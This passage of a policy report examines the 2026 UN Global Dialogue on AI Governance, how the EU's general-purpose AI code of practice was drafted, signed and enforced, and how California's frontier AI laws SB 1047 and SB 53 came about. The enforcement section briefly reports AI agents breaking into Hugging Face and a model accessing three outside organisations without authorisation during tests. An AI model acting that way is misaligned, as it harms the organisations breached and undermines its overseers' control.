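One government representative and one non-government representative co-chaired each discussion, and people who wanted to speak from the floor had to sign up in advance. The rest of the programme was mainly speeches by governments, the scientists' presentation and a plenary session for all groups. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions later complained that governments and other participants had few chances to engage with each other directly.

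Attendance figures vary. The United Nations' *FAQ* lists more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. Even by the lower count, far more governments took part than the 91 countries and organisations that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, though attending a meeting commits a government to less than endorsing a text.

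### What the co-chairs' summary is

On the first day a reporter asked whether there would be a joint statement or anything else concrete. López answered that the co-chairs would condense the written submissions, the consultations and the two days of discussion into a summary, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs had not published the summary by the end of July, and civil society groups were still telling them what it should contain.

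The published summary identifies four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces them, and in short they are:

- AI holds significant promise, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries gain the capacity to use it well, beyond mere access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
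- Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, need attention throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to work together.

The summary contains the co-chairs' own observations and is, in the UN's words, "not a negotiated outcome document". No government signed it or has to act on it. A delegation could let a paragraph pass even if it disagreed, so "convergence" here reflects what two experienced diplomats heard, which is much weaker evidence of agreement than a vote or a signature. The summary's formal role is to inform the next round of talks.

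The five civil society coalitions wanted the summary to make precaution the baseline for developing and deploying AI. They also wanted it to call for bans or moratoria, often called red lines, on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and on systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Neither precaution nor red lines made it into the four areas of convergence, although Guterres named red lines among his four priorities in Geneva, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. The four areas do include human rights and children, but the co-chairs and the president of the General Assembly had also stressed both subjects, so civil society can't claim sole credit for their inclusion.

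The UN also points to an online "partnerships hub" with more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives. The hub may help people find partners, but López described these as initiatives "that are already happening", so their number is weak evidence of what the Dialogue caused.

### Governments put capacity-building first

The consultation form included a question on which of the resolution's seven themes were priorities for urgent action (see the OECD's 2026 response). Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked highly, as did AI's social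 and economic implications.

The ranking is a rough guide, because all the respondents volunteered and the ITU's announcement gives the order without the margins or the number of governments that replied. The ranking also leaves out differences within groups. For example, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) began its list of priority issues with the interoperability of countries' approaches to governance. The ITU's announcement also describes continuing the process as an "area of consensus", citing more than 500 submissions that supported it. That is about a third of the total, although the others did not necessarily oppose it.

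Even a rough ranking matters, because governments alone will decide the next text. The resolution instructs the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold talks among governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas". Other groups may contribute but have no part in the agreement. If the text needs the support of nearly every state, it will have to offer something to the governments that put capacity-building first. Most of them have no frontier developer, so they would gain little from a clause on testing frontier models unless it came with access to the results, training for their regulators or money. The easiest text to agree would therefore be specific about capacity and general about safety. The four areas of convergence already lean that way, since one is devoted to capacity, another includes it, and none mentions testing or controlling the most capable models.

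A stronger safety text would probably have to be part of a bargain. Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, propose a single agreement with six annexes. One would set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and another would widen access to computing power and data, giving each side a reason to accept the other's priority. But a dispute over one annex could hold up the rest.

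Capacity-building and safety also overlap, so a form that lists them as separate themes makes them look more opposed than they are. Researchers from developing countries told a meeting in Geneva on 8 July that safeguards are significantly easier to defeat in languages with few digital resources. A programme that helps a government test models in its own languages would count as both capacity-building and safety work.

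### The United States, China and the developing countries

The United States objects to the premise of the Dialogue. In September 2025, the week the UN formally launched it, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, as Axios (2025) reported. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) added that governance has to be local because it must serve the needs of particular people. The United States still took part in Geneva at a lower level, where a senior adviser from Kratsios's office spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Aneja and Gupta nonetheless criticise its "absence".

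The United States does cooperate with other countries on AI, but on terms it sets. Less than two weeks before the Dialogue, it hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. At the summit, 34 other countries signed a joint statement that favours growth. El Salvador, whose ambassador was about to co-chair the Dialogue, joined Pax Silica at the same event. Governments evidently do not feel they have to choose between Pax Silica and the Dialogue.

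China's public position is almost the opposite. Its ambassador in Geneva told the Dialogue that countries should start from universal benefit and uphold the UN as the main channel for AI governance, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). On 16 July, nine days after the Dialogue closed, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered there. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organization as an independent body guided by the purposes of the UN Charter. Tanner and colleagues see it as an attempt to build an alternative structure for AI governance. It could complement the UN, but it also gives China a forum at home if the UN process stalls.

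Developing countries have the most to gain from a forum in which every state is equal. They often speak at the UN through the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 countries. In Geneva, Uruguay delivered the G77's joint statement with China, *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries run together, made the most direct demand for money. Its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) called for governments to carry out their existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress. Guterres has pressed for a global fund for AI. When a journalist asked how large it would be, the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, could not give a figure, but she expected the fund to exist by the next Dialogue.

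Some advocates for developing countries disagree that building AI capacity should come first. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, object to the assumption that more access to AI is desirable in itself. They argue that this assumption draws attention away from who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. They also regret that the Dialogue largely left out AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. The mandate is the reason warfare was left out, but it did not prevent governments from discussing surveillance by police or other civilian agencies.

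### "Governing AI Together"

The day after the Dialogue ended, 180 people met at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, for a separate event convened by civil society groups, universities and the UN's human rights office. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), 70 came from civil society, 39 from standards bodies and foundations, 35 from universities and think tanks, 19 from governments and 17 from industry. López and Tammsaar discussed the process they had just run, and participants then split into four groups for discussions in which remarks would not be attributed to speakers.

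The four groups largely agreed that international meetings on AI had let people exchange views but had not shown them how their contributions shaped the outcome. Participants asked for clearer procedures and selection criteria. They said that affected communities had so far had "symbolic inclusion" and needed real influence. They also pressed for agreed red lines and for developers to be obliged to keep their systems controllable.

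Only about a tenth of those present represented governments, so the complaint mainly reflects the view of people who can speak at the Dialogue but will not decide what its texts say. It is still fair, because although the UN has published the written submissions and says they informed the agenda, comparing them with the summary does not show why the co-chairs kept one proposal and dropped another. The co-chairs could answer much of the criticism by listing the main proposals with a sentence on what happened to each. This would tell contributors which arguments had failed, though it would not prove that the submissions had influence.

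Some participants were unsure what the Dialogue is for. Hickok and colleagues, who work on a project to widen participation in AI governance, praise the co-chairs for organising a coherent and inclusive event in little more than six months. But they find a "glaring lack of clarity" about its purpose and its relationship to the summits in New Delhi and Geneva.

### The case for a forum that binds nobody

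Defenders of the Dialogue reply that the UN's broad membership gives it a legitimacy that a smaller group cannot offer, even before its members agree on anything. Camelli and de Mooij concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards. But 118 countries belong to none of the other international initiatives on AI governance, and rules made without them may look like the preferences of a few rich states and companies.

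The UN also defends the decision not to negotiate, arguing that a summary by the co-chairs lets every country take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of formal bargaining. This argument has some merit. Small delegations can rarely spare people for weeks of argument over wording, and the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris statement, could attend in Geneva without having to decide whether to sign anything. In a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues, several specialists thought the Dialogue gave governments in the Global South their first real chance to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found it abstract.

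Aneja and Gupta doubt that these countries need another forum for discussion. Researchers and campaigners had documented many of the harms long before the Dialogue, and the UN has no authority to turn what people said in Geneva into enforceable duties. Aneja and Gupta want the UN to work towards mandatory disclosure by frontier developers and to give regulators practical tools such as procurement standards. Camelli and de Mooij also think talk is not enough, so they want governments to negotiate an agreement. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a universal forum can produce one. Baerbock told reporters that countries need not wait for all 193 to agree, because progress at the UN has usually begun with an alliance from several regions acting first.

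The argument from legitimacy will be easier to judge after the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. If countries that other forums leave out have gained influence, the common understandings should include something they asked for and richer states had resisted. Baerbock's successor appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as the new co-chairs in October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Whatever governments agree will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly can also use the review to decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue.

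## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is backed by a binding law, the AI Act, unlike the summit declarations and the UN summary. The Act states developers' duties in a few lines each, and the code describes one way to fulfil them. Developers can decline to sign the code but must still obey the Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code between September 2024 and July 2025, and about 1,000 participants could comment, according to Euronews (2025).

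### Why the Act needed a code

The AI Act is a product safety law. Such laws state what a product must achieve and rely on harmonised standards for the technical detail. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that European standards bodies write these standards, but they had none ready for general-purpose models when the Act came into force in August 2024. Article 56 therefore made the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, responsible for getting a code written. The experts who drafted the code saw it as a temporary measure until standards are ready.

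All developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 also requires developers of models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Act does not specify who should carry out the evaluations or how many days a company has to report an incident.

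The arrangement also has a political origin. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and another group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, traces it to the final negotiations on the Act in December 2023. By this account, negotiators weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose AI after heavy lobbying and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. The technical and political explanations can both be true, because a code is quicker to update than a statute and also gives companies another chance to influence the rules.

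Signing the code makes it easier for a company to prove that it complies. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. A company that does not sign has to devise its own method and defend it. But following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

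### Ten months of drafting

The AI Office began with a public consultation, which closed in September 2024 and drew 427 submissions. It then approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. They worked in four groups, covering transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. The office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead the groups and write the text, and required them to have expertise and no financial interests. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Rishi Bommasani, later a lead writer of the California report, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

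Participants could comment on three drafts:

| Text | Published | Time to comment | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Two weeks | 22 measures, with many open questions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Just under four weeks, over Christmas | 21 commitments, with some trial performance indicators |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Until 30 March | 18 commitments, no performance indicators |
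| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | 12 commitments in three chapters |

The short timetable limited how far the chairs could act on comments. The first round brought 354 submissions, and the chairs published the next draft three weeks after it closed. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they acknowledged that they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details, and that they might not yet have got to the passages that had not changed.

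The chairs also met other groups separately. They held a first workshop with model developers on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared (Lacourt, 2024, *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). In December they discussed progress with the European Parliament, and the AI Board received a briefing.

The performance indicators were the most important general loss. They would have given each measure a test, sometimes a numerical one, that outsiders could use to check whether a company had kept its promise. The chairs dropped them in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The AI Office can see from the reports what a company did, but there is more room to argue about whether it did enough. The drop in the number of commitments matters less, because the chairs merged many of them.

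The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, and the chairs missed it by about ten weeks. Technology companies meanwhile pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act. The Commission refused, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Developers therefore had just over three weeks with the final code before the duties it explains took effect.

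### What changed in the safety chapter

The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. It centres on a safety framework, published in summary, of the kind companies had promised in Seoul. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) names the Seoul commitments among its sources. The drafts differed considerably in how they treated the list of risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

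**The list of systemic risks** became shorter. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft introduced a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration". Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, objected that this made it optional to address risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment.

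Discrimination was still on the compulsory list at that point. Google and Microsoft then argued in confidential papers to member states that it should move to the optional list. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the papers and found that the two companies had used identical wording. The third draft made this change. Civil society groups protested in an open letter, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern".

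The final chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider a wider set of possible harms, including discrimination, and decide which are systemic for their model. This partly answers the critics' objection, but the company still makes the first judgement about those harms.

The sequence suggests that the two companies got what they asked for, but the chairs might instead have moved discrimination because of the Act's legal definition. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can also discriminate. The lobby papers were a response to the second draft, so they cannot explain why that draft split the list. Automated AI research also lost its separate place on the list, and Corporate Europe Observatory does not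 connect that change with any company.

The final code kept a requirement for **outside evaluation**, with exceptions. The first draft would have committed signatories to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing" by the AI Office or suitable third parties before releasing a model. It did not define "sufficient", and the chairs asked participants when such testing might be unnecessary. Under Appendix 3.5 of the final *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, both the company's own staff and independent evaluators must test the model. A company can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. If it cannot find an evaluator, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

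A representative of a non-profit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation, though far less than it resisted the copyright rules. The exceptions are in the industry's interest, but they also address a real shortage of qualified evaluators, which the chairs had raised in their first draft. The final rule is narrower than the first version and easier to enforce, because a regulator can ask a company whom it approached and when, whereas the word "sufficient" was too vague to check.

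**Incident reporting** became stricter in one way and looser in another. The first draft covered both serious incidents and near-misses but gave no deadlines, and the chairs had yet to settle what a serious incident was. The final chapter sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
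| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Companies no longer have to report a near-miss on its own, although they may have to describe related near-misses when they report a serious incident. This is a substantial omission, because near-misses are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weakness before anyone gets hurt.

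### Did developers have privileged access?

Model developers met the chairs in workshops that about 350 other organisations could not attend. Nearly half of the invited companies (15) were from the United States, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

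Civil society groups attended working group meetings and large plenaries, where they could not unmute themselves or write comments. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, others voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. The groups had long asked for a workshop of their own but did not get one until after the third draft, when the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

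Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber developers in a plenary, but a workshop for some thirty companies gives each company far more time with the people writing the text than a plenary does.

Complaints grew as drafting neared its end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the closing stage. The US government had also written to the Commission to object to the code. The chairs finished the text in private, so linking late meetings to late changes is harder than comparing the published drafts.

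Across those drafts, the chairs made several concessions on copyright, where companies pushed hardest. The second draft asked developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the proposed measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft only required developers to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The chairs similarly softened a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright.

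A separate complaint concerned Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the consultants the Commission had hired to help run the process. Wavestone had been helping Microsoft sell its AI assistant to French companies, Intellera belonged to a partner of several large developers, and the policy centre's paying members included the biggest technology companies. The consultants' tasks included summarising the written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may still be a political problem. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, because they felt the Commission had not responded.

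The chairs, by contrast, had openly listed the developer workshops as part of the process, alongside the surveys, the working groups and the meetings with governments. They also stressed their independence and the "substantial changes" they had made in response to feedback from all sides. The Commission likewise presents the code as the work of independent experts in a multi-stakeholder process. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

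There is strong evidence that access was unequal, but weaker evidence that the workshops changed the text. Google and Microsoft sent national governments the papers that match the third draft, so their arguments may have reached the chairs that way. The companies could also refuse to sign, and a code without the leading developers would have been nearly useless. One civil society representative thought the drafters were trying to give companies just enough to make them sign. Opening the workshops to everyone would have made the concessions easier to see, but the companies could still have refused to sign.

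### Who signed

The day after the code was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI were still undecided about signing it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Google, which had earlier cast doubt on its participation, warned when it signed that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

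Meta refused to sign the code. In early 2025 it had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist had said it would sign only if the text changed significantly. Meta objected that the final version created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Its refusal counts against the idea that developers simply dictated the text, although concessions that failed to satisfy Meta may have been enough for Google.

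xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that part but considered the copyright rules an overreach and thought other requirements would harm innovation. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. This partial signature was possible because the chairs had divided the final code into separate chapters.

Of the 16 companies that originally signed the Seoul commitments, eight have signed the whole code and xAI has signed part of it. The other seven, including Meta, Samsung and Zhipu, are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Some may have no model on the European market powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply, so not signing does not always mean a company opposes the code. A taskforce chaired by the AI Office gives signatories a regular channel to the regulator and discusses how to apply the code consistently.

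### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix problems and have a model withdrawn from the market. According to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

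The AI Office began using these powers on 24 August, when it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other firms' models.

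The AI Office's first hard case arose from the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model accessed three outside organisations without authorisation. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that both companies later handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

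The Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that officials were preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not opened formal proceedings or fined anyone under these rules by then.

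The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Both breaches happened during tests, so lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as its sale or use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the code's safeguards will be weakest before release, when a new model's abilities are least well understood.

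OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, so the cases will also test what difference signing makes. Following the code could help the companies show that their precautions were adequate. The code also gives the AI Office specific commitments to check, such as the five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, though that deadline may not apply to testing.

The office has few people to do this work. Its AI safety unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and about 40 by the autumn. It can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, has said enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter to EU leaders, several research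 and advocacy groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to independently check claims about computing power and test results.

Later amendments did not change this part of the Act much. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. But the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on the original date, even though companies had asked for a delay in 2025.

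### The European Expert Forum on Frontier AI

While the AI Office prepared to enforce the code, it also asked experts how Europe could build its own frontier models. The European Expert Forum on Frontier AI met on 23 April 2026 to advise on a planned Frontier AI Initiative, whose goals are competitiveness, sovereignty and security.

The European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* invited European developers, investors, industrial companies and other frontier AI experts, who had to provide evidence that they were eligible. Anyone else with an interest could send a written statement. These entry rules favoured people who build or pay for AI. The discussion took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

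On 15 July the office published a summary of findings from more than 100 experts and a list of the forum's members. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026), the experts expected frontier AI to drive one of the most consequential technological shifts in recent history and recommended strategic action to build frontier AI capability in Europe. The recommendations are not binding, and because of the Chatham House Rule, outsiders cannot tell which ones came from companies that stand to benefit from public support.

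The forum and the code serve different purposes, but they could conflict. If the initiative succeeds, the AI Office will have to enforce safety duties on the European developers that its own programme helped to create.

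## California's expert working group and the frontier AI laws that followed

California's legislature passed two frontier AI safety bills by the same senator a year apart. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025. In between, a group of academics published a report that Newsom had asked for. The second bill also required much less of AI companies, so the report may not be the only reason he signed it.

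The California experts, unlike the chairs of the EU code, wrote principles and left the rules to legislators. Those rules would apply to much of the industry, since by Newsom's count 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are based in California.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent disasters on the scale of mass deaths or crippled public infrastructure. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Mission Local, their developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause such a disaster, undergo annual outside audits and keep a "kill switch" to shut the model down. The governor and the legislature would have appointed a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, would have governed the new regime.

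The bill divided AI researchers and Democrats more than it divided the two parties. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another leading AI researcher, supported it, as did Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Google, Meta and OpenAI's leaders opposed it, while Anthropic gave qualified support to an amended version. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition. Eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom to oppose the bill, calling the risks "hypothetical".

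In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the argument that California had no role. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. Small, specialised models might be as dangerous as expensive ones, he argued, so a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how a model was used and would have applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. He wrote that any California law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

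Newsom announced the same day that he had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Economic Security California Action, which had co-sponsored the bill, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that he had forfeited the country's most promising chance of responsible guardrails.

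### How the working group wrote its report

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Twenty other people from the same institutions helped to write, edit or advise on the report. None of the contributors represented an AI company. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, but Bengio, who had supported it, was one of about two dozen outside reviewers of the draft.

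The group took its account of AI's capabilities and risks largely from Bengio's international report and ran no experiments. It then looked for lessons in how governments had handled earlier technologies. Tobacco companies had suppressed independent research, and energy companies had known more about climate change than they told the public. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should use a company's expertise but have someone independent check its claims, an approach they called "trust but verify". They cited seat belts and building codes as examples of safety rules that had not held an industry back.

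The working group also addressed the standard of evidence Newsom had used to reject SB 1047. It responded to the evidence dilemma by arguing that sound evidence includes simulations, historical comparisons and scientific reasoning as well as harms that have already happened. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. This argument made it easier to justify a law before a catastrophe, though it did not settle how demanding the law should be.

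The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments through an online form. Academia, industry and civil society each submitted at least a quarter of them. Some commenters thought the comparison with the tobacco and oil industries was unfair, because AI companies already publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models. Others doubted that California's government had the expertise to regulate AI, or pointed out that there were few qualified evaluators and no agreed standards for their work. Commenters disagreed most sharply over using computing power to decide which models to regulate. All who discussed it saw significant flaws, but some still thought it necessary.

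The final version came out on 17 June 2025 with a section-by-section list of changes. The group added new evidence of risk, including company tests that suggested their models were close to helping novices make biological weapons. It also strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on computing power and paid more attention to models that companies use internally before release. The group explained how it used comments more fully than the UN co-chairs explained how they used their submissions. But it summarised the comments without naming their sources, so readers cannot match each change to a company or campaign group.

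### What the group recommended

The group based its transparency recommendations on how little companies disclosed. In a 2024 index it cites, major developers scored an average of 31% for explaining how they reduced risks and 15% for showing what effects their models had once in use. The group wanted companies to disclose more about where their training data comes from, their safety practices, their security, their testing before release, and the effects of their models after release. It thought much of this would cost little to provide because companies already collect the information for their own use.

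A developer can disclose only what it knows, which is why Bommasani and colleagues called outside evaluation "essential". Companies' terms of service often prohibited safety research, so an independent researcher who exposed a flaw risked losing access to the model or being sued. The group favoured a "safe harbor", a legal protection for good-faith research like the one security testers have for ordinary software.

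The group noted that many whistleblower laws protect only employees who report a violation of the law. If an AI company released a model in breach of its own safety policy but broke no law, an employee who reported this might have no protection. The group therefore suggested that legislators consider covering good-faith reports of risk, and perhaps extending protection to contractors.

The group proposed requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to report them voluntarily. It recommended defining reportable events narrowly at first and widening the definition with experience, since trivial reports had overwhelmed regulators in other fields. It also advised using existing legal powers where possible.

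Finally, the group advised against using general measures of company size, such as the number of employees, to decide which companies a law covers, because a small firm like China's DeepSeek can build an influential model while a huge company may only be experimenting with AI. It thought computing power worked best as a simple first filter, followed by closer examination of a model's risks and its effect on society. It also advised legislators to make whatever criteria they chose easy to change.

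### What became law

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate first passed it in May, before the report was finished. On 9 July, three weeks after the report was published, he expanded the bill to require transparency from the largest AI companies. In his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he said the new provisions drew on the group's recommendations.

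| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group's report | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train; some duties for suppliers of computing power | Avoid general measures of company size; do not rely on computing power alone | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
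| Safety plans | Publish a plan; the attorney general may see the unredacted version | Disclose safety, security and testing practices | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model; no state right to see redacted parts |
| Outside evaluation | Annual independent audit | Essential; protect independent researchers | No audit and no researcher protection; companies disclose any use of outside evaluators |
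| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Consider covering contractors and reports of risk where no law is broken | Employees responsible for critical safety risks; contractors excluded |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life; the public may also report |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No recommendation | No requirement |
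| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for repeat violations | No figure | $1 million per violation |
| Public computing | Create CalCompute, a public cloud | No recommendation | Consortium to design CalCompute |

The working group's recommendations on transparency and incident reporting carried over into law most fully. The largest developers must publish and follow their safety frameworks, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. This last requirement matches a point the working group strengthened between its draft and final reports. Incident reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services, which also accepts them from the public, as the group had suggested.

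SB 53 protects some whistleblowers who reasonably believe there is a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. But late amendments limited this protection to employees in critical safety roles. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how the changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

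The revenue threshold goes against the group's advice because it measures a company's income instead of its model's risks. The computing-power threshold is closer to what the group wanted. According to the San Francisco Public Press, only five companies met both thresholds in September 2025: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A firm below the revenue threshold that trained an equally powerful model would escape most of the duties.

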